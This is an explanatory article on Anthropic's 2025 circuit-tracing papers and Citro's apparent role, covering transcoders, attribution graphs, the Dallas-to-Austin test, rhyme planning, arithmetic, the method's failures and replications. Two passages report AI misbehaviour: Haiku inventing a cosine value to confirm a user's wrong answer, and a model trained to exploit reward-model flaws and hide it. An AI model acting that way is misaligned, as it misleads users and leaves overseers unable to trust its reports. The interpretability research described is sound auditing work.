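On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that name Citro as a core contributor. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method for following the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used that method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released the previous October.

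Citro had not been a core contributor to the 2024 features paper, so his role seems to have grown. But the label was also more widely shared, with eight of 27 authors on *Circuit Tracing* receiving it, compared with two of 26 in 2024. Citro led neither of the later papers. Emmanuel Ameisen was lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, according to Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, and Jack Lindsey is first author of the other. Citro's specific tasks are unconfirmed. He may have worked on the tooling or the interactive interface for exploring the results, since either would suit what he did in 2024, but this is only a guess.

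### Replacing part of the model

Models like Claude alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which use neurons to process the information at each token. The 2024 features described the activations at one point in the model but did not explain how the model got from one feature to the next.

A transcoder is meant to fill that gap. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the features at each layer, the predicted output of layer ℓ is

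ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a₁ + W(2→ℓ)a₂ + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where each W is a grid of learned weights. Training uses the same kind of loss as for a sparse autoencoder, added up over all the layers, except that the penalty levels off for strongly active features. This gives training less reason to shrink them.

Letting features write to several layers makes the results easier to read. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version had Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

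The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. Replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder produces a replacement model. In tests on a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time. The team had excluded tokens that the original predicted easily, so this figure understates overall agreement, but it is still too low for the replacement to serve as a guide to the original.

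The team therefore corrects the replacement for each prompt. They run the original model, record how much each token draws on the others (the attention patterns), and reuse those patterns in the replacement. They also add an error term to supply whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP layer produced (3, 1) and the transcoder predicted (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

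### The capital of the state containing Dallas

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in training.

To find out, the team computed an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

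A = a × w

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the effect of one unit of it on the second. With the attention patterns fixed, the effects on a feature simply add up. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with activity 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, which contributes 2. A feature for "state" contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 2.9. If the "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1, it becomes active at 2.9. Error terms have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, so the trail ends wherever one of them matters most.

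Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It calculates the share of each node's input that comes from each source, then multiplies the shares along every path to the output. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 69% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", that path has a strength of about 0.28. The program adds up the strengths of the paths from each node and removes the nodes with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones together.

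In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". Direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" suggest that a memorised shortcut also operates alongside the two-step route.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the team tested them on Haiku itself by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

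In the most convincing test, the team swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. An intermediate step about the state explains that answer, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not. Swaps with other places worked too, though the features for some places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

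These tests somewhat favor the method because the researchers usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the results.

### Rhymes, sums and invented working

Less expectedly, the same approach suggested that Haiku sometimes plans rhymes before writing a line of poetry. The team asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku ended its second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Such steering had no effect at other tokens. In a test on 25 poems, the team activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of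 the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks some of the features.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other handled the last digits, with a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The team warned against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

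The model needs an intermediate feature like "6 and 9" because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which don't equal 5.

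The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When the team asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one, but nothing in the graph corresponded to that method.

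In another experiment, more relevant to safety, the team asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and confirmed the user's answer, although the correct answer is 3. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer to 1 or 2, the invented cosine changed to match. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

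The team also examined a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one when they removed the chat format. The model had also learned, without direct training, to follow a poem with an unrequested verse about the poem. Suppressing the feature and several related ones cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is encouraging, but in both experiments the researchers had a good idea of what they were looking for, which they would often lack in a real audit.

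### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Someone with practice could often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, plus time for the tests. This is fast for research but far too slow for checking a model's everyday output by hand.

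Attention causes many of the failures. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the text after "(B)", but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The team then found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Activating them on option C made Haiku choose C.

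Error terms can also hide the important part of a computation. When the team disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. This is a problem for safety work, since unusual prompts are often the ones that matter most.

Larger transcoders make fewer errors but tend to divide concepts too finely. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One feature in the smallest transcoder was active on six of the prompts, while almost half of the relevant features in the largest were active on only one each.

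The replacement model may also not work the same way as the original. To test this, the team made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences grew over later layers, so a long chain of arrows is less reliable than a single one. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that finding nothing worrying would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

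### Criticism and replication

A LessWrong post, *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, argues that the problem lies in the training. The penalty rewards a transcoder for using few features, and a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later ones. Suppose a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The transcoder could learn to go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and avoid the penalty for a "Texas" feature. Its outputs might be just as accurate, but the graph would lack a step the model took. The post draws on experiments by Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher and acknowledges feedback from Joshua Batson, a core contributor to both Anthropic papers. Replying to a commenter, its author insisted that the missing features were not a one-off error, but said that more case studies were coming to make the claim more robust.

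Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this risk. Their Copenhagen example may have been easier to read partly because it left out steps that the original model performs. In August 2025, Anthropic published its own study of how transcoders go wrong, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

The objection barely weakens the main Dallas result, because the graph did include the "Texas" step and the swap confirmed that step in Haiku itself. It casts more doubt on the supposed shortcut, because this bias would produce direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin". Those arrows are therefore weak evidence that Haiku had memorised the answer.

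Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. They can use the method on open models, and the tools announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made that much easier. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the release on 29 May 2025, working with the research group Decode Research. The library, described in PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph from pretrained transcoders, displays it in a browser and lets users change features to test it. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts a version that needs no installation. Whether Citro worked on the release is unconfirmed.

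Training a transcoder from scratch takes a lot of computing time but is feasible. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, would take about 210 hours to train on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They estimated 3,844 hours for a transcoder with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter version. For *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire trained its own transcoder, largely following the published method. Its researchers also joined others from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind in publishing replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

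The Dallas prompt has become a standard test case. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. This makes it less likely that the result was specific to Claude or to Anthropic's transcoder.

Researchers have also begun to automate the slow work of labelling and grouping features. *ADAG* sorts the features into 64 groups and has a language model describe what activates each group and what the group promotes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from a graph for Gemma 2 2B and has a language model write four or five variations on the prompt that keep its structure but change the places or things. If a feature stays active when the prompt names another city instead of Dallas, it is probably not about Dallas. This automation could reduce the time spent on each graph, but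 it can't recover a step that the transcoder missed.

### Citro's later work

The two papers of March 2025 are the latest known publications to name Citro. Between then and July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team released about twenty items, several of which deal with the weaknesses described above. In July 2025 the team published a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to attribution graphs. In May 2026 it published a method for training Claude to translate its internal activations into ordinary language. Lindsey and colleagues had expected such changes and called their own method a stepping stone.

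Three of the team's short notes in *Circuits Updates* do not list Citro as an author. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) wrote about features and learning from examples in a prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later features help predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a new kind of sparse autoencoder. Each note has only two or three authors, so his absence is weak evidence about whether he was still on the team. It is unconfirmed whether he is an author of any of the longer papers.

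His latest dated affiliation is Anthropic, in March 2025. His GitHub profile also lists the company, but the entry is undated, so it doesn't show that he still works there in December 2026.
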